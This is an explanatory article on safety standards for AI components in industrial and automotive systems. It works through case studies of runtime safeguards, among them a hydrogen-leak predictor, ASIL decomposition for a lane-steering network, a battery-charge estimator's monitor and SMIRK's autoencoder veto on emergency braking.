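*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applies TR 5469 to refuelling ships with compressed hydrogen. Hydrogen burns at concentrations from 4% in air. If it leaks into the space around a ship's tank connection and sensors detect that concentration, a conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves and stops the pumps. The shutdown is costly and disruptive, so the researchers wanted to warn operators early enough to avoid it.

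In the AI system, seven small neural networks first estimate the leakage rate from sensor readings taken in the first ten seconds of a leak. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction, then forecasts the hydrogen concentration around the space. As the forecast approaches the limit, the system recommends measures such as ventilation, water sprinklers or slower refuelling, and an operator decides whether to take them.

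The shutdown operates independently, with its own logic and valves and no AI, and must achieve the required integrity by itself. The researchers therefore class the AI system as level D. They add an input guard that checks for missing or frozen sensor signals, and a monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs and unreliable internal behaviour. Neither is part of the safety function, so a fault in either should not affect the shutdown.

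The data came from 22 experiments and 10 computer simulations of hydrogen released into a 5.8-metre channel with 29 sensors. The estimated leakage rate was off by 0.052 grams per second on average, for leaks of up to 1.27 grams per second. The forecast of hydrogen concentration was off by about 1.8 percentage points when it used the true leakage rate. The true rate is unknown in service, and using the estimated rate instead raised the error to about 2.5 points.

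That is a large error for a system that has to warn people before the concentration reaches 4%. The average includes readings far above 4%, where errors may be larger, so it doesn't directly show how well the system warns near the limit. The uncertainty bands are cautious, because those meant to contain 95% of readings contained 99%. But they were almost 13 percentage points wide on average, so an operator may often see a band that includes both safe and flammable concentrations.

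The errors were worst for the most dangerous leaks, those above 1 gram per second. The researchers had few data in this range, and the networks severely underestimated the leak, which made the forecast concentrations too low as well. The researchers acknowledge this and rely on the shutdown to contain the risk. The predictor would be unacceptable as a safety function, and the case for using it depends on the conventional system beside it.

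Flehmig and colleagues tested the predictor and not the safeguards. They still have to build the input guard and the monitor in concrete form, and they took the shutdown from published descriptions of refuelling systems. Level D thus rests on an argument about a design:

- the shutdown achieves its integrity without the AI system;
- the AI system can only recommend actions;
- faults in the AI system cannot spread to the shutdown.

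The shared sensors belong to the shutdown system, and the AI system receives copies of their readings. As long as this connection is one-way, the AI system cannot disable the shutdown. But a sensor that reads too low could both delay the shutdown and produce a reassuring forecast, so the forecast isn't an independent second line of defence.

A more basic objection is that level C seems to fit better. The predictor is meant to reduce how often the shutdown has to act, and a change in the demand rate is TR 5469's own example of level C. Flehmig and colleagues could reply that a shutdown designed without any credit for the forecasts is at least as safe when the forecasts help. That is true, but bad forecasts could lead operators to wait when the raw readings alone would have made them act, and the AI system would then have caused a demand on the shutdown. The level matters because at level C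 the developers would have to justify the learned models' class and could not let them learn in service, an option they mention as an advantage of level D.

### A safety envelope for Hitachi's robots

The predictor only advises people. *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a safeguard for AI that controls a machine directly. The institute developed a safety architecture for Hitachi between August 2024 and March 2025. In simulation, a robot arm had to move a workpiece to a target while a person entered the workspace in various ways. The arm's planner had learned its movements by trial and error, which does not guarantee safe output.

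The institute identified the AI's risks step by step and surrounded the planner with an "AI Safety Envelope" of self-protecting, self-monitoring and self-checking measures. It describes the envelope as an implementation of TR 5469's architectural measures. Across 10,000 simulated scenarios, each measure raised the share that ended safely, and all of them together raised it more than any one alone. This supports the advice in clause 10.2 that options can usefully coexist, at least for a simple task.

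The envelope also stopped the arm in some scenarios that the planner would have completed safely. Fraunhofer IKS considers the lost productivity acceptable but doesn't quantify it or the gain in safety. A factory couldn't use the results to claim a SIL. It would also have to show that people behave in the workspace as they did in the simulation.

### From guidance to requirements

TR 5469 can inform developers but can't impose requirements on them. ISO/IEC is turning it into a technical specification, TS 22440, which can contain requirements. ISO/IEC originally planned one document, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, to hold both requirements and guidance. On 6 May 2024 it dropped that project and added *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* to its work programme.

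The successor to ISO/IEC TR 5469 now has three parts. According to ISO/IEC, Part 1 sets requirements for the processes, methods and architectures in all three situations, including the use of conventional safety functions to guard AI systems. It also extends the third situation, using AI to design and develop safety functions, to include verifying them. Part 2 contains guidance and comes from a joint group of AI and functional safety experts, according to the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body. Part 3 gives examples of application. The comment period on its committee draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026, and Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development later that year.

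The revision of IEC 61508 is further along. IEC registered the final draft of Part 2, on hardware and systems, in May 2026. Voting on Parts 1, 2 and 7 closed on 13 November. Part 7, which describes techniques, has a revised annex on "proven in use", the practice of using an element's operating history as evidence of its safety. IEC lists new wording, explanations and examples among the changes. Flehmig and colleagues hope to adapt this kind of evidence to AI, but concede that a good record in training and validation is no substitute for experience in operation.

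The current edition of IEC 61508 contains very little about AI. Its software part has an entry titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", which *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) interprets as advice against any AI at SIL 2 or above. Judging by its title, however, the entry seems to concern only AI that corrects faults. TR 5469 reproduces the title and notes that the entry is under review.

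The draft third edition uses the technology classes instead. The version BSI released for comment ties one of them, class II, to TS 22440. A developer who wants a SIL for a safety function that contains a class II network, such as the warehouse platform's protective stop, would therefore have to meet the requirements of TS 22440. Today the developer can choose which of TR 5469's suggestions to follow.

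Less would change for the truck's laser scanner, which already falls under IEC 61508 as a conventional safety function. The new requirements would concern the scanner's relationship with the AI component, because Part 1 of TS 22440 covers architectures in which conventional functions supervise AI. The specification is still a draft, so it remains open whether developers will have to use one of the options in clause 10.2, or prove independence in a particular way, before they claim level D. Precise rules on independence would be valuable, because stricter requirements for AI inside safety functions will give developers more reason to argue that their AI is outside them.

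## ISO/PAS 8800 and the road-vehicle standards: one safeguard spread over several clauses

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (PAS 8800, 2024) is the car industry's counterpart to TR 5469. It adapts TR 5469's patterns for redundant architectures to vehicles, but it does not use the classes or usage levels and has no separate clause for mitigation. It covers safeguards in its clauses on requirements, design, testing, safety analysis and operation, much as the IET divides them among its pillars. But PAS 8800 also has requirements for passing results from one activity to another, so a team is less likely to overlook a safeguard between them.

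### Three standards, three sources of error

ISO 26262 is the road-vehicle version of IEC 61508. It deals with hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken wire, a memory fault or a programming error. BSI's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018), the British edition of one part of ISO 26262, explicitly excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when nothing in it is broken.

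That exclusion matters for AI because an emergency brake that mistakes a bridge for a lorry may contain no fault. ISO 21448 covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". ISO's *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, the project for its second edition, calls the causes "functional insufficiencies", which means that either the specification or the implementation's performance is inadequate. Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems*, explain that engineers look for "triggering conditions" that expose these weaknesses. For the brake, that might be a low bridge just beyond the crest of a hill.

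PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI elements. Most errors of a learned model fall under ISO 21448, because a network that misses a pedestrian is usually running as its developers built it. But ISO 21448 applies only where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance, which falls under PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448.

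### Hazard analysis stays with the vehicle

ISO excludes hazard analysis and risk analysis from the scope of PAS 8800 and leaves them to vehicle-level work under the other standards. This makes sense because a missed stop sign causes harm only if the car drives on. PAS 8800 applies once the vehicle team has found the hazards, derived safety requirements and allocated some of them to the AI system, which is the AI component together with the software immediately around it.

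*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) shows the handover for a network that finds stop signs in camera images. The vehicle team first decides how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. From the number of signs on a typical route, it works out the acceptable chance of missing each one. It then considers the camera's frame rate, the number of detections the car needs before it acts, and the braking distance on a bad road. From these, it derives a requirement that the network correctly detect stop signs in 95% of the frames where a sign is within 80 metres.

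This is much more useful to a developer than "detect stop signs reliably", but the translation leaves out how the misses are distributed across signs and frames. If a network misses one frame in twenty at random, the misses are harmless because the car sees each sign in many frames. A network that detects nineteen signs in every frame but never detects the twentieth also scores 95%, and the car drives through that junction without stopping. Fog and dirty lenses tend to cause this second kind of error because they affect many frames in a row.

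*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects more broadly that PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves part of the time. The paper proposes its own framework as a remedy, so the framework's developers have an interest in finding a gap. But *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey of monitors, also calls the effect of perception errors on the safety of the whole system "an unsolved problem". If the error rates set for the AI component are wrong, a team can follow every clause of PAS 8800 and still build the wrong safeguard.

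### An image check, clause by clause

In Hawkins's example, software prepares each camera image before the network receives it. This software might also act as a runtime safeguard by rejecting images that are too dark or too noisy, or that reveal a damaged camera, and a rejection could trigger a safe state elsewhere in the vehicle. Hawkins mentions this check only briefly, but it is simple enough to follow through the whole of PAS 8800. The middle column of the table applies each clause to the check.

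| Clause | What the team does about the image check | Where the result goes |
|---|---|---|
| 9, AI safety requirements | States which images the network must handle and which ones the check must reject | To the designers, and to the vehicle team if the AI system can't cope with some conditions |
| 10 and Annex G, architectural and development measures | Chooses the check and argues that it reduces the risk from the network's errors | To the testers, who compare the finished system with the design |
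| 12, V and V | Tests the check alone, then with the network, then in the vehicle | To the safety analysts |
| 13, safety analysis | Looks for dangerous errors that the check lets through, and for their causes | Back to requirements and design |
| 14.6.2, technical measures in operation | Runs the check in service and decides what its alarms should lead to | Back to requirements, and to retraining if necessary |

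Clause 9 does the most to stop the check from being an afterthought. Every refined requirement has to trace either to a requirement from the vehicle team or to a possible cause of error. For example, "reject images darker than a set level" would trace to darkness, a possible cause of error. The team must also write requirements that support the safety measures in operation, so it has to consider clause 14 while the car is still years from the road. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), which applies PAS 8800 to a driving feature, adds that weaknesses found in operation should also feed into the requirements.

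Clause 10 gives designers more freedom. They need sufficient measures "such as architectural, development or a combination of both", and an argument that the combination works. For dark images, the check would be an architectural measure, and training the network on more night scenes would be a development measure. In the August 2024 draft of Annex G, ISO lists redundancy, unfamiliar data and environmental monitoring alongside data augmentation and tuning training settings. The annex is informative, so teams can ignore it. As Hawkins restates it, the clause doesn't require a team to put anything outside the model, and a team under time pressure may well prefer more training data to a new component. TR 5469 gives a good argument against this preference, which is that developers can't be sure what the extra data did.

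Hawkins's fog test is the clearest example of how test results feed back into requirements. The developers need the network to reach a mean average precision of at least 0.9. This score combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are right and how well it locates them. The chosen network meets the requirement up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale. Clause 9 requires the developers to report this limitation to the vehicle team, which could have the check reject hazier images or keep the car from driving itself in fog. Either way, the threshold would come from a measurement, which is better than a guess made at the start of the project.

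Analysts working under clause 13 look for reasons the AI system might miss a sign. This work is easy to confuse with vehicle-level hazard analysis, which identifies who might get hurt if the car misses one. The clause 13 analysts may find that the check passes a sharp, well-lit image in which a branch covers half the sign. No limit on darkness or noise will catch that, so the team has to improve the network or find another source of information, such as a map of stop signs.

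Each alarm during operation also provides information about the network. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor that logs violations so that developers can refine either the AI model or its safety specification. Developers should be careful when refining the specification, because loosening a limit reduces alarms without making the car safer.

The arrangement has a weak point at the border of the AI system, because the check is inside the system and the safe state it triggers is outside. A car that brakes hard whenever it rejects an image could cause a rear-end collision, which Hawkins recognises as a danger of false detections. The vehicle team is responsible for that hazard, but will consider it only if the AI team describes how often the check rejects images and for how long. The three safety requirements and two machine-learning requirements in Hawkins's example all concern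 the network's accuracy, not the check. Hawkins warns that the example doesn't address everything in PAS 8800, so the omission isn't evidence of a bad process, but it does show how a safeguard can appear in a design without anyone having specified it.

### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

PAS 8800 takes its grades of rigour, the automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from ISO 26262. They run from A to D, the strictest. Analysts choose the level based on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. Below ASIL A is QM (quality management), which means a developer's ordinary quality process is enough.

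Requirements inherit the ASIL of the safety goal they come from. If a goal is ASIL D and an AI component has to help meet it, the component gets ASIL D as well, which is almost impossible for a neural network to meet. ASIL decomposition is the permitted way to avoid this. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) gives three reasons for using it: a complex element may be unable to meet a high ASIL, meeting it may cost too much, or the element's developers may not have followed ISO 26262. All three could easily apply to an AI component.

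Suppose an AI component steers a car along its lane from camera images. One of the vehicle team's ASIL D requirements is that the system must never steer so sharply that the car's sideways acceleration exceeds 3 metres per second squared. For a car with wheelbase L at speed v, and ignoring tyre slip, that limits the angle of the front wheels to

δ = arctan(3L/v²).

With a wheelbase of 2.7 metres, the limit is about 4.6 degrees at 36 km/h and 0.5 degrees at 108 km/h. A simple limiter can calculate the limit from the speed alone and clip any larger command.

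ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2011) contains the rules for splitting the requirement. ISO replaced this edition in 2018, but the splits of ASIL D that engineers used afterwards are the same. The team would proceed as follows:

1. It takes this one requirement by itself, because it must consider each requirement individually.
2. It writes two redundant requirements, one for the AI component and one for the limiter. Each must satisfy the original requirement without help from the other.
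3. It chooses a permitted split, which for ASIL D means C with A, B with B, or D with QM.
4. It allocates the two requirements to sufficiently independent elements and analyses dependent failures, meaning failures that could affect both.
5. It marks each new grade with the original one in brackets, as in QM(D), so that nobody later forgets where the requirement came from.

If QM counts as zero and ASIL A to D count as one to four, the two parts of a permitted split always add up to the original level. ASIL C, for example, can become B and A, or C and QM. A team may split a requirement more than once, but the total can't fall. An ASIL B monitor beside a QM component is therefore not a valid split of an ASIL D requirement, however good the monitor is.

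Splitting the requirement as B with B would require the AI component itself to reach ASIL B. Running two copies of the same network would not achieve this, because identical software generally fails in the same ways, and ISO does not normally accept such copies as a reason to lower the ASIL. D with QM looks far more attractive because the limiter takes ASIL D and the AI component needs only ordinary quality management. ISO also recommends giving the higher grade to the safety mechanism.

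Splitting a requirement lowers the grade of a part but leaves the grade of the whole unchanged. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) is therefore misleading when it refers to "the reduction of overall system safety requirements". The steering system still has to meet the original requirement, and its targets for random hardware failures don't change.

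### When QM for the AI component is not enough

The claim fails most obviously when the monitor can't meet a safety requirement alone. Suppose another ASIL D requirement forbids the system from steering the car out of its lane. A gentle drift with a sideways acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared moves the car a metre to the side in two seconds, enough to cross a lane marking. The limiter permits this acceleration because it is far below the limit, so the limiter can't satisfy the second requirement. The AI component therefore keeps its ASIL D for that requirement, even though it is QM for the first. Describing the component simply as "QM, because we have a monitor" skips the first two steps.

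It also fails if the limiter and the AI component aren't independent. If both rely on the same speed signal, and that signal shows half the true speed, the AI component may steer as if for a slow corner and the limiter will allow it. Because the limit depends on the square of the speed, the car could reach a sideways acceleration of 12 metres per second squared, which is more than ordinary tyres can hold. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that, under ISO 26262, the redundant requirements go back to the initial ASIL if the elements aren't sufficiently independent. The 2018 edition of the standard added more guidance on analysing dependent failures, including an annex with a framework for finding them.

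Another difficulty arises if the monitor works by switching the AI component off. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that ISO 26262 tacitly treats a switched-off function as safe. That is reasonable for a lane assistant with an attentive driver but not for a driverless car. When switching off can't prevent the violation, the standard requires the team to show that the independent elements will be sufficiently available. A driverless car therefore needs a recovery function to steer it to a stop, and if the AI component is only QM, that function must carry the high grade, like the monitor. The element that switches between the AI component and the recovery function generally can't have its ASIL lowered either.

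Finally, an ASIL covers only malfunctions, as does the certificate for the warehouse truck's scanner. Engineers could build a lane monitor to ASIL D, with excellent hardware and flawless code, that doesn't recognise faded lane markings. The monitor would be working as designed, so the problem would fall under ISO 21448. In principle the team should notice at the second step that this monitor doesn't satisfy the requirement by itself. But an ASIL D rating isn't evidence of coverage, so a safety case needs that evidence as well.

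### A monitor that is itself an AI component

The lane monitor, too, would probably have to learn from images to notice faded markings. PAS 8800 covers AI that serves as a safety mechanism as well as AI that performs a function, provided that safety requirements can foreseeably be allocated to it. ISO equates these uses with TR 5469's usage levels A1, A2 and C.

A learned monitor therefore has to go through clauses 9 to 14, with its own requirements, training data, tests and analysis. If the team has chosen the split of D with QM, the monitor must meet the full ASIL D, so the most demanding evidence is again about a learned model. PAS 8800 doesn't prescribe how to produce that evidence. ISO says that AI applications are too varied and change too fast for it to set detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk, and it asks each project for its own assurance argument.

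Experiments by Scholz and colleagues at the chipmaker Infineon and Fraunhofer IKS suggest how hard this can be even in a simple case. Their AI component estimates an electric motor's rotor position from currents and voltages, which removes the need for a physical sensor. They set a tolerance of 3 degrees based on simulations of the whole motor control, and required at least 95% of estimates to stay within it under every disturbance they considered realistic. The network passed for most kinds of disturbance, but a constant offset in its inputs could push its estimates out of tolerance.

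The researchers then tried four detectors of unfamiliar inputs. A good detector would raise an alarm when a disturbance was large enough to mislead the network, and not otherwise. None fully did this for changes in signal strength, noise, load, time shifts or constant offsets, and the best detector varied by disturbance. All four missed brief faults that affected about 1% of the data, which was acceptable only because the network tolerated them. Scholz and colleagues conclude that such detection may not be enough on its own and recommend combining it with checks elsewhere in the system.

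The test used one motor with a top speed of 6,000 revolutions per minute, so the ranking of the detectors may not carry over to a car. The recommendation still seems sound, and following it for constant offsets can be very simple. The current sensors should read zero when the motor is at rest and without power, so a conventional rule can find an offset that the detectors struggled with. Scholz and colleagues propose monitoring at three levels: the AI component, the system around it and the whole vehicle. Safeguards that need no machine learning can go at the two outer levels, and they are the best candidates for the high ASIL.

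### Automated driving and the next editions

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), or TS 5083, covers some of the vehicle-level work that PAS 8800 leaves out. It applies to level 3 automation, where a person must take over on request, and level 4, where the car must reach a safe state without human help. Its guidance covers safety principles, design, verification and validation, and the period after deployment, and Annex B applies PAS 8800 to automated driving. A vehicle team could use TS 5083 to decide what the car should do after the image check rejects a frame. ISO marked the document for revision on 1 December 2025, seven months after publishing it.

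PAS 8800 is also changing. ISO listed it for revision in February 2026 and at first planned to split it into two publicly available specifications, but abandoned *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* in March. On 7 October 2026 it registered two projects for full international standards instead. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will contain definitions and concepts, and *Part 2* will contain general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts may refine these for particular methods, such as machine learning. If ISO keeps to this plan, a safeguard for a neural network could be spread over several documents as well as several clauses, and the requirements for handing over results would matter even more.

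The older standards are changing more slowly. According to ISO, comments on a working draft of the decomposition rules in ISO 26262 closed on 3 March 2026. Omnex (2026), a training company, expects the standard's third edition in the second quarter of 2028. Until then, teams will split requirements using rules that ISO wrote with conventional software in mind.

Two supporting reports from DIN, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, may help sooner. Work on both began on 2 June 2026. An agreed way to measure a monitor's coverage would be especially useful, because a team that wants to rate its AI component QM has to show that the monitor can meet the requirement alone, and each team currently decides for itself what evidence is enough.

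## A battery estimator and a pedestrian braking system: two safeguards followed from hazard to test

PAS 8800 leaves each project to make its own case that its AI is safe enough. Two published studies involving the Swedish research institute RISE show how engineers approach this. In one, a conventional monitor guards a neural network that estimates the charge left in an electric car's battery. In the other, the safeguard for a simulated pedestrian emergency braking system is itself a learned model. Both safeguards work by blocking the AI component's output, but they need very different evidence.

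### An estimate that reads too low

A battery's state of charge is its remaining charge as a percentage of its capacity. Conventional systems estimate it by counting the charge that flows in and out, looking up the value that corresponds to the battery's resting voltage, and using electrochemical models. The relationship between a battery's measurements and its state of charge is nonlinear and changes with temperature and age, which makes a learned estimator attractive. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, examine one that uses voltage, current and temperature.

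The battery management system relies on the estimate to prevent overcharging. If the battery is full and the estimate is 70%, the system may keep charging it. The battery can then overheat, its electrolyte can decompose, and in extreme cases it goes into thermal runaway, in which heat from chemical reactions speeds up those same reactions. Skoglund and colleagues therefore focus mainly on underestimates, which they associate with the worst hazard, the battery releasing gas into the passenger compartment.

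They specify only the safeguard's aim, which is that a wrong estimate must not lead to thermal runaway. They assign no ASIL and set no limits for voltage, temperature or reaction time.

### A monitor on voltage and temperature

The architecture is a well-known pattern that pairs an actuator, here the neural network, with a simpler monitor. The monitor contains no AI and uses voltage and temperature to block the estimate before it can cause thermal runaway. For example, a common type of lithium-ion cell should not go above about 4.2 volts, so a monitor could be set to trigger at that voltage regardless of the network's output.

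Skoglund and colleagues exempt the network from safety requirements only if the monitor can intervene in all of the network's failure modes, the same condition that applies to splitting an ASIL. Their monitor handles only some of these failure modes.

To divide the work, they treat the estimator as a sensor and take the measures that ISO 26262 lists for sensors. They assign three to the monitor and three to the AI component:

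| Measure | Assigned to | Faults it should reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing redundant inputs or models | Monitor | Constant offset; value stuck within the valid range |
| Correlating different sensors | Monitor | Constant offset; oscillation |
| Plausibility checks | Monitor | Constant offset; value out of range |
| Online monitoring of behaviour | AI component | Value stuck within the valid range; oscillation |
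| Test patterns with known answers | AI component | Value stuck within the valid range; constant offset |
| Checking the range of inputs | AI component | Value out of range |

All four kinds of fault appear in both halves of the table. This gives two chances to catch each fault, but the division doesn't settle who is responsible when an estimate sticks at 70% and nobody notices. The last row is also odd, because Skoglund and colleagues could have assigned the input range check to the conventional side and had less to prove about the network. The check takes a line or two of ordinary code, and they explain elsewhere that conventional pre-processing falls under ISO 26262 even inside an AI system.

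### Fault injection, but not into the monitor

Skoglund and colleagues tested an existing estimator that bases each prediction on the preceding 300 readings. They corrupted its inputs by fixing a single bit at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge of the battery, and compared the predictions with those from clean data. Testing both values for 62 bits in each of three inputs takes 372 runs.

Faults in the voltage signal caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. The effect also depended on the charge level. With bits stuck at 1, voltage faults mattered most below about 44% charge, current faults above about 73% and temperature faults below about 33%. A team that tested the estimator only on a half-full battery could easily miss all three effects.

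The cause is the way computers store numbers. The bits that matter here set a number's order of magnitude. The software scales each input to lie between 0 and 1. If one of these bits is stuck at 1, a scaled voltage of 0.4 can become 1.6, which a range check would catch. If a higher bit is stuck at 0, the voltage becomes almost 0, which is still within range, so engineers need one of the other measures to catch the error.

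These results show that the estimator needs a safeguard, but they are weak evidence about the hazard. Skoglund and colleagues measured the size of each error but not its direction, although only underestimates lead to overcharging. They also used only discharge data, whereas the hazard arises during charging. They consider the results illustrative for charging too, and note that an estimate that is too low at the end of a discharge is still too low when charging begins.

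They did not test the monitor, and leave that to future work. Testing it with a faulty voltage sensor seems particularly urgent. In their diagram, the network and the monitor receive the same input signals. The monitor relies on two of them, temperature and voltage, and voltage faults distorted the network's estimates most. A voltage sensor that reads too low could therefore make the network underestimate the charge and also keep the monitor from detecting the error, which would be a common-cause failure. The monitor would still have temperature, but a battery may already be in danger by the time it is hot.

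### SMIRK: two hazards that pull in opposite directions

The braking system, SMIRK, is older and far better documented. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code, its data and a safety case for its machine-learning component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They followed ISO 21448 and AMLAS, a University of York method for building such cases. RISE restricts the case to problems that machine learning introduces, assumes everything else complies with ISO 26262, and forbids using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

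SMIRK's operational design domain is deliberately narrow. The simulated car drives on a rural single-lane road at up to 70 km/h, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. A human driver is in charge throughout, and SMIRK only brakes.

Borg and colleagues identified two hazards in a hazard analysis workshop. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the severity is very high, but controllability is also high because the driver can still brake. If SMIRK brakes for something that isn't a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking, the severity is high and the driver can do almost nothing. They designed the safeguard to address ghost braking.

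That was a change from the plan in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), where the same kind of safeguard was meant to deal with missed pedestrians by rejecting unfamiliar images and asking the driver to take over. The 2021 paper also explains that ghost braking is a concern because another car may hit the braking car from behind. Guarding against ghost braking makes sense on a real road, but the operational design domain covered by SMIRK's safety case contains no other cars, so the safeguard protects mainly against a collision that cannot happen there.

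The top requirement is that SMIRK brakes "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues split it in two. The "if" became a requirement to identify pedestrians whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds. The "only if" became a requirement to reject false positives that do not resemble the training data. They then set numerical targets, including these:

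- correct detection of at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres;
- misses in no more than 7% of cases within 50 metres;
- false positives in no more than 0.1% of images within 80 metres;
- in 99% of sequences of five images, no more than one miss.

These targets apply to the pedestrian recognition component as a whole, including the safeguard. No target limits how many real pedestrians the safeguard itself may reject.

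### A veto on braking

SMIRK decides whether to brake in a chain of steps:

1. The radar finds an object, and the software calculates the time to collision. Below four seconds, it passes on the latest camera image.
2. A neural network looks for a pedestrian in the image.
3. If it finds one, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
4. A rule engine makes sanity checks, such as that pedestrians do not fly.
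5. If everything agrees, the car brakes at full force.

SMIRK's safeguard comes after the pedestrian detector, so it can only veto braking and can't correct for a pedestrian the detector missed. Blocking the battery estimator's output leads towards a safe state as long as charging stops, but blocking the detector's output in SMIRK lowers the risk of needless braking while raising the risk of hitting a pedestrian.

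The second network is an autoencoder. It compresses an image to a much smaller set of numbers and tries to rebuild the original from them. Training teaches it to rebuild images like those it has seen, so it usually does worse on anything else. For an image with n pixel values x₁ to xₙ and rebuilt values x′₁ to x′ₙ, the error is

E = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

SMIRK rejects the image if E is more than 0.004. Borg and colleagues chose this threshold because it rejected about as many validation images as there were true outliers among them. They did not derive it from facts about roads or people.

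SMIRK's developers settled other parts of the design by experiment as well. Giving the autoencoder the whole camera image helped it detect nightfall or heavy fog, but it couldn't tell a cone from a person because the background obscured the difference. They tried three ways of cropping to the detected object and kept the one that worked best. Even then, the autoencoder was so unreliable at close range that they switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. They also decided that an object, once rejected, stays rejected. As a result, SMIRK never brakes for a pedestrian it has mistakenly rejected, although without this rule it could correct the mistake a tenth of a second later.

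### What independent testing found

The simulator offered eight human figures and five simple shapes. Borg and colleagues trained both networks on three adults in ordinary clothes, plus a few images of cylinders to show the detector what is not a pedestrian. Engineers who had not developed the model ran the final verification on a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, cubes and pyramids, none of which had been used in training. Keeping the test objects separate from the training objects was the most valuable part of the test design.

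| Images within 80 metres | False positives | Missed pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' test, detector alone | 444 | 173 |
| Developers' test, with safeguard | 13 | 193 |
| Independent verification, detector alone | 330 | 210 |
| Independent verification, with safeguard | 23 | 2,972 |

In both tests, the detector failed the target for false positives until the safeguard was added, and the safeguard rejected every simple shape. The safeguard caused only 20 extra misses in the developers' test but 2,762 in the independent verification, where nine more pedestrian images were missed for every false positive removed. That ratio depends on the mix of images, 97% of which contained a pedestrian, but the increase from 20 to 2,762 needs an explanation.

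The safeguard added 13 misses for the businesswoman, 203 for the child and 2,546 for the construction worker, who was the only man in the verification data. The detector had recognised him in all these images, but the autoencoder rejected them, probably because his work clothes looked unlike anything in its training data. All the added misses were within 50 metres, where the driver has the least time to compensate.

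Borg and colleagues report these figures but do not discuss the construction worker, and they conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. It does meet most of the targets. For example, the miss rate within 50 metres rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, still well below the 7% limit. However, the requirement for sequences allows only 1% of five-image sequences to contain more than one miss, while the test reports apply a limit of 3%. The detector alone met the specified limit with a rate of 0.13%, but adding the safeguard raised the rate to 2.3%, which exceeds it.

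The tests of the whole system did not reveal this. Borg and colleagues reduced 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian, distance, speed and angle to 25 scenarios that cover every pair of values. They added 13 with simple shapes and repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10%. SMIRK braked for the pedestrian at the first opportunity in all 25 and never braked for a shape. It still hit two pedestrians who started within 20 metres of the car, one of them at almost full speed.

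The construction worker appeared in four of the 25 scenarios, or eight runs including repeats. The safeguard had rejected 3.8% of the images in which the detector recognised him. If each run had that chance of failing, all eight would pass about 73% of the time. Eight passes are therefore very weak evidence against a fault of this size, which only the test on 208,884 separate images revealed.

Simulation also makes this kind of safeguard look better than it would on a real road, where a deer or a blowing plastic bag would be a harder test than a simulated pyramid. Borg and colleagues warn that their scenes contain only scripted objects, so the objects that SMIRK must not brake for vary far less than they would in real traffic.

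### From unfamiliar images to missed people

The autoencoder rejected the construction worker because he did not resemble the training data, which is much of what its written requirement called for. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review of such detectors, warns against confusing unfamiliar inputs with unsafe ones. It distinguishes inputs outside the operational design domain from inputs inside it that the model has not learned properly. SMIRK's domain explicitly includes road workers, so he belongs to the second group, and the right response was to improve the training data. The review also finds that researchers have done little to verify such detectors for safety-critical use.

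*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) instead trains the monitor to predict whether the detector has missed anyone in an image, using training images labelled by whether it did. The monitor compares the detector's internal signals with the output of DINO, a general-purpose vision model. It turns each into a list of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. A large angle means that the detector has probably missed someone.

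Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in ordinary photographs. The researchers set each monitor to raise a false alarm on 5% of the images the detector had handled correctly. Among the images their own monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5% of people. With three standard monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs, it found only 65.1% to 65.5%, barely more than without a monitor. This is strong evidence that unfamiliarity is the wrong thing to measure when the hazard is a missed person in an everyday scene.

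The advantage shrinks when the images really are unfamiliar. Across cartoons, paintings, bad weather and three other kinds of image, the new monitor averaged 34.2%, against 32.8% for the best of those three older detectors. Two of the older detectors did better on line drawings. Even with ordinary photographs, about one person in six in the accepted images went undetected, so the monitor could support an emergency brake but could hardly meet a high integrity target by itself.

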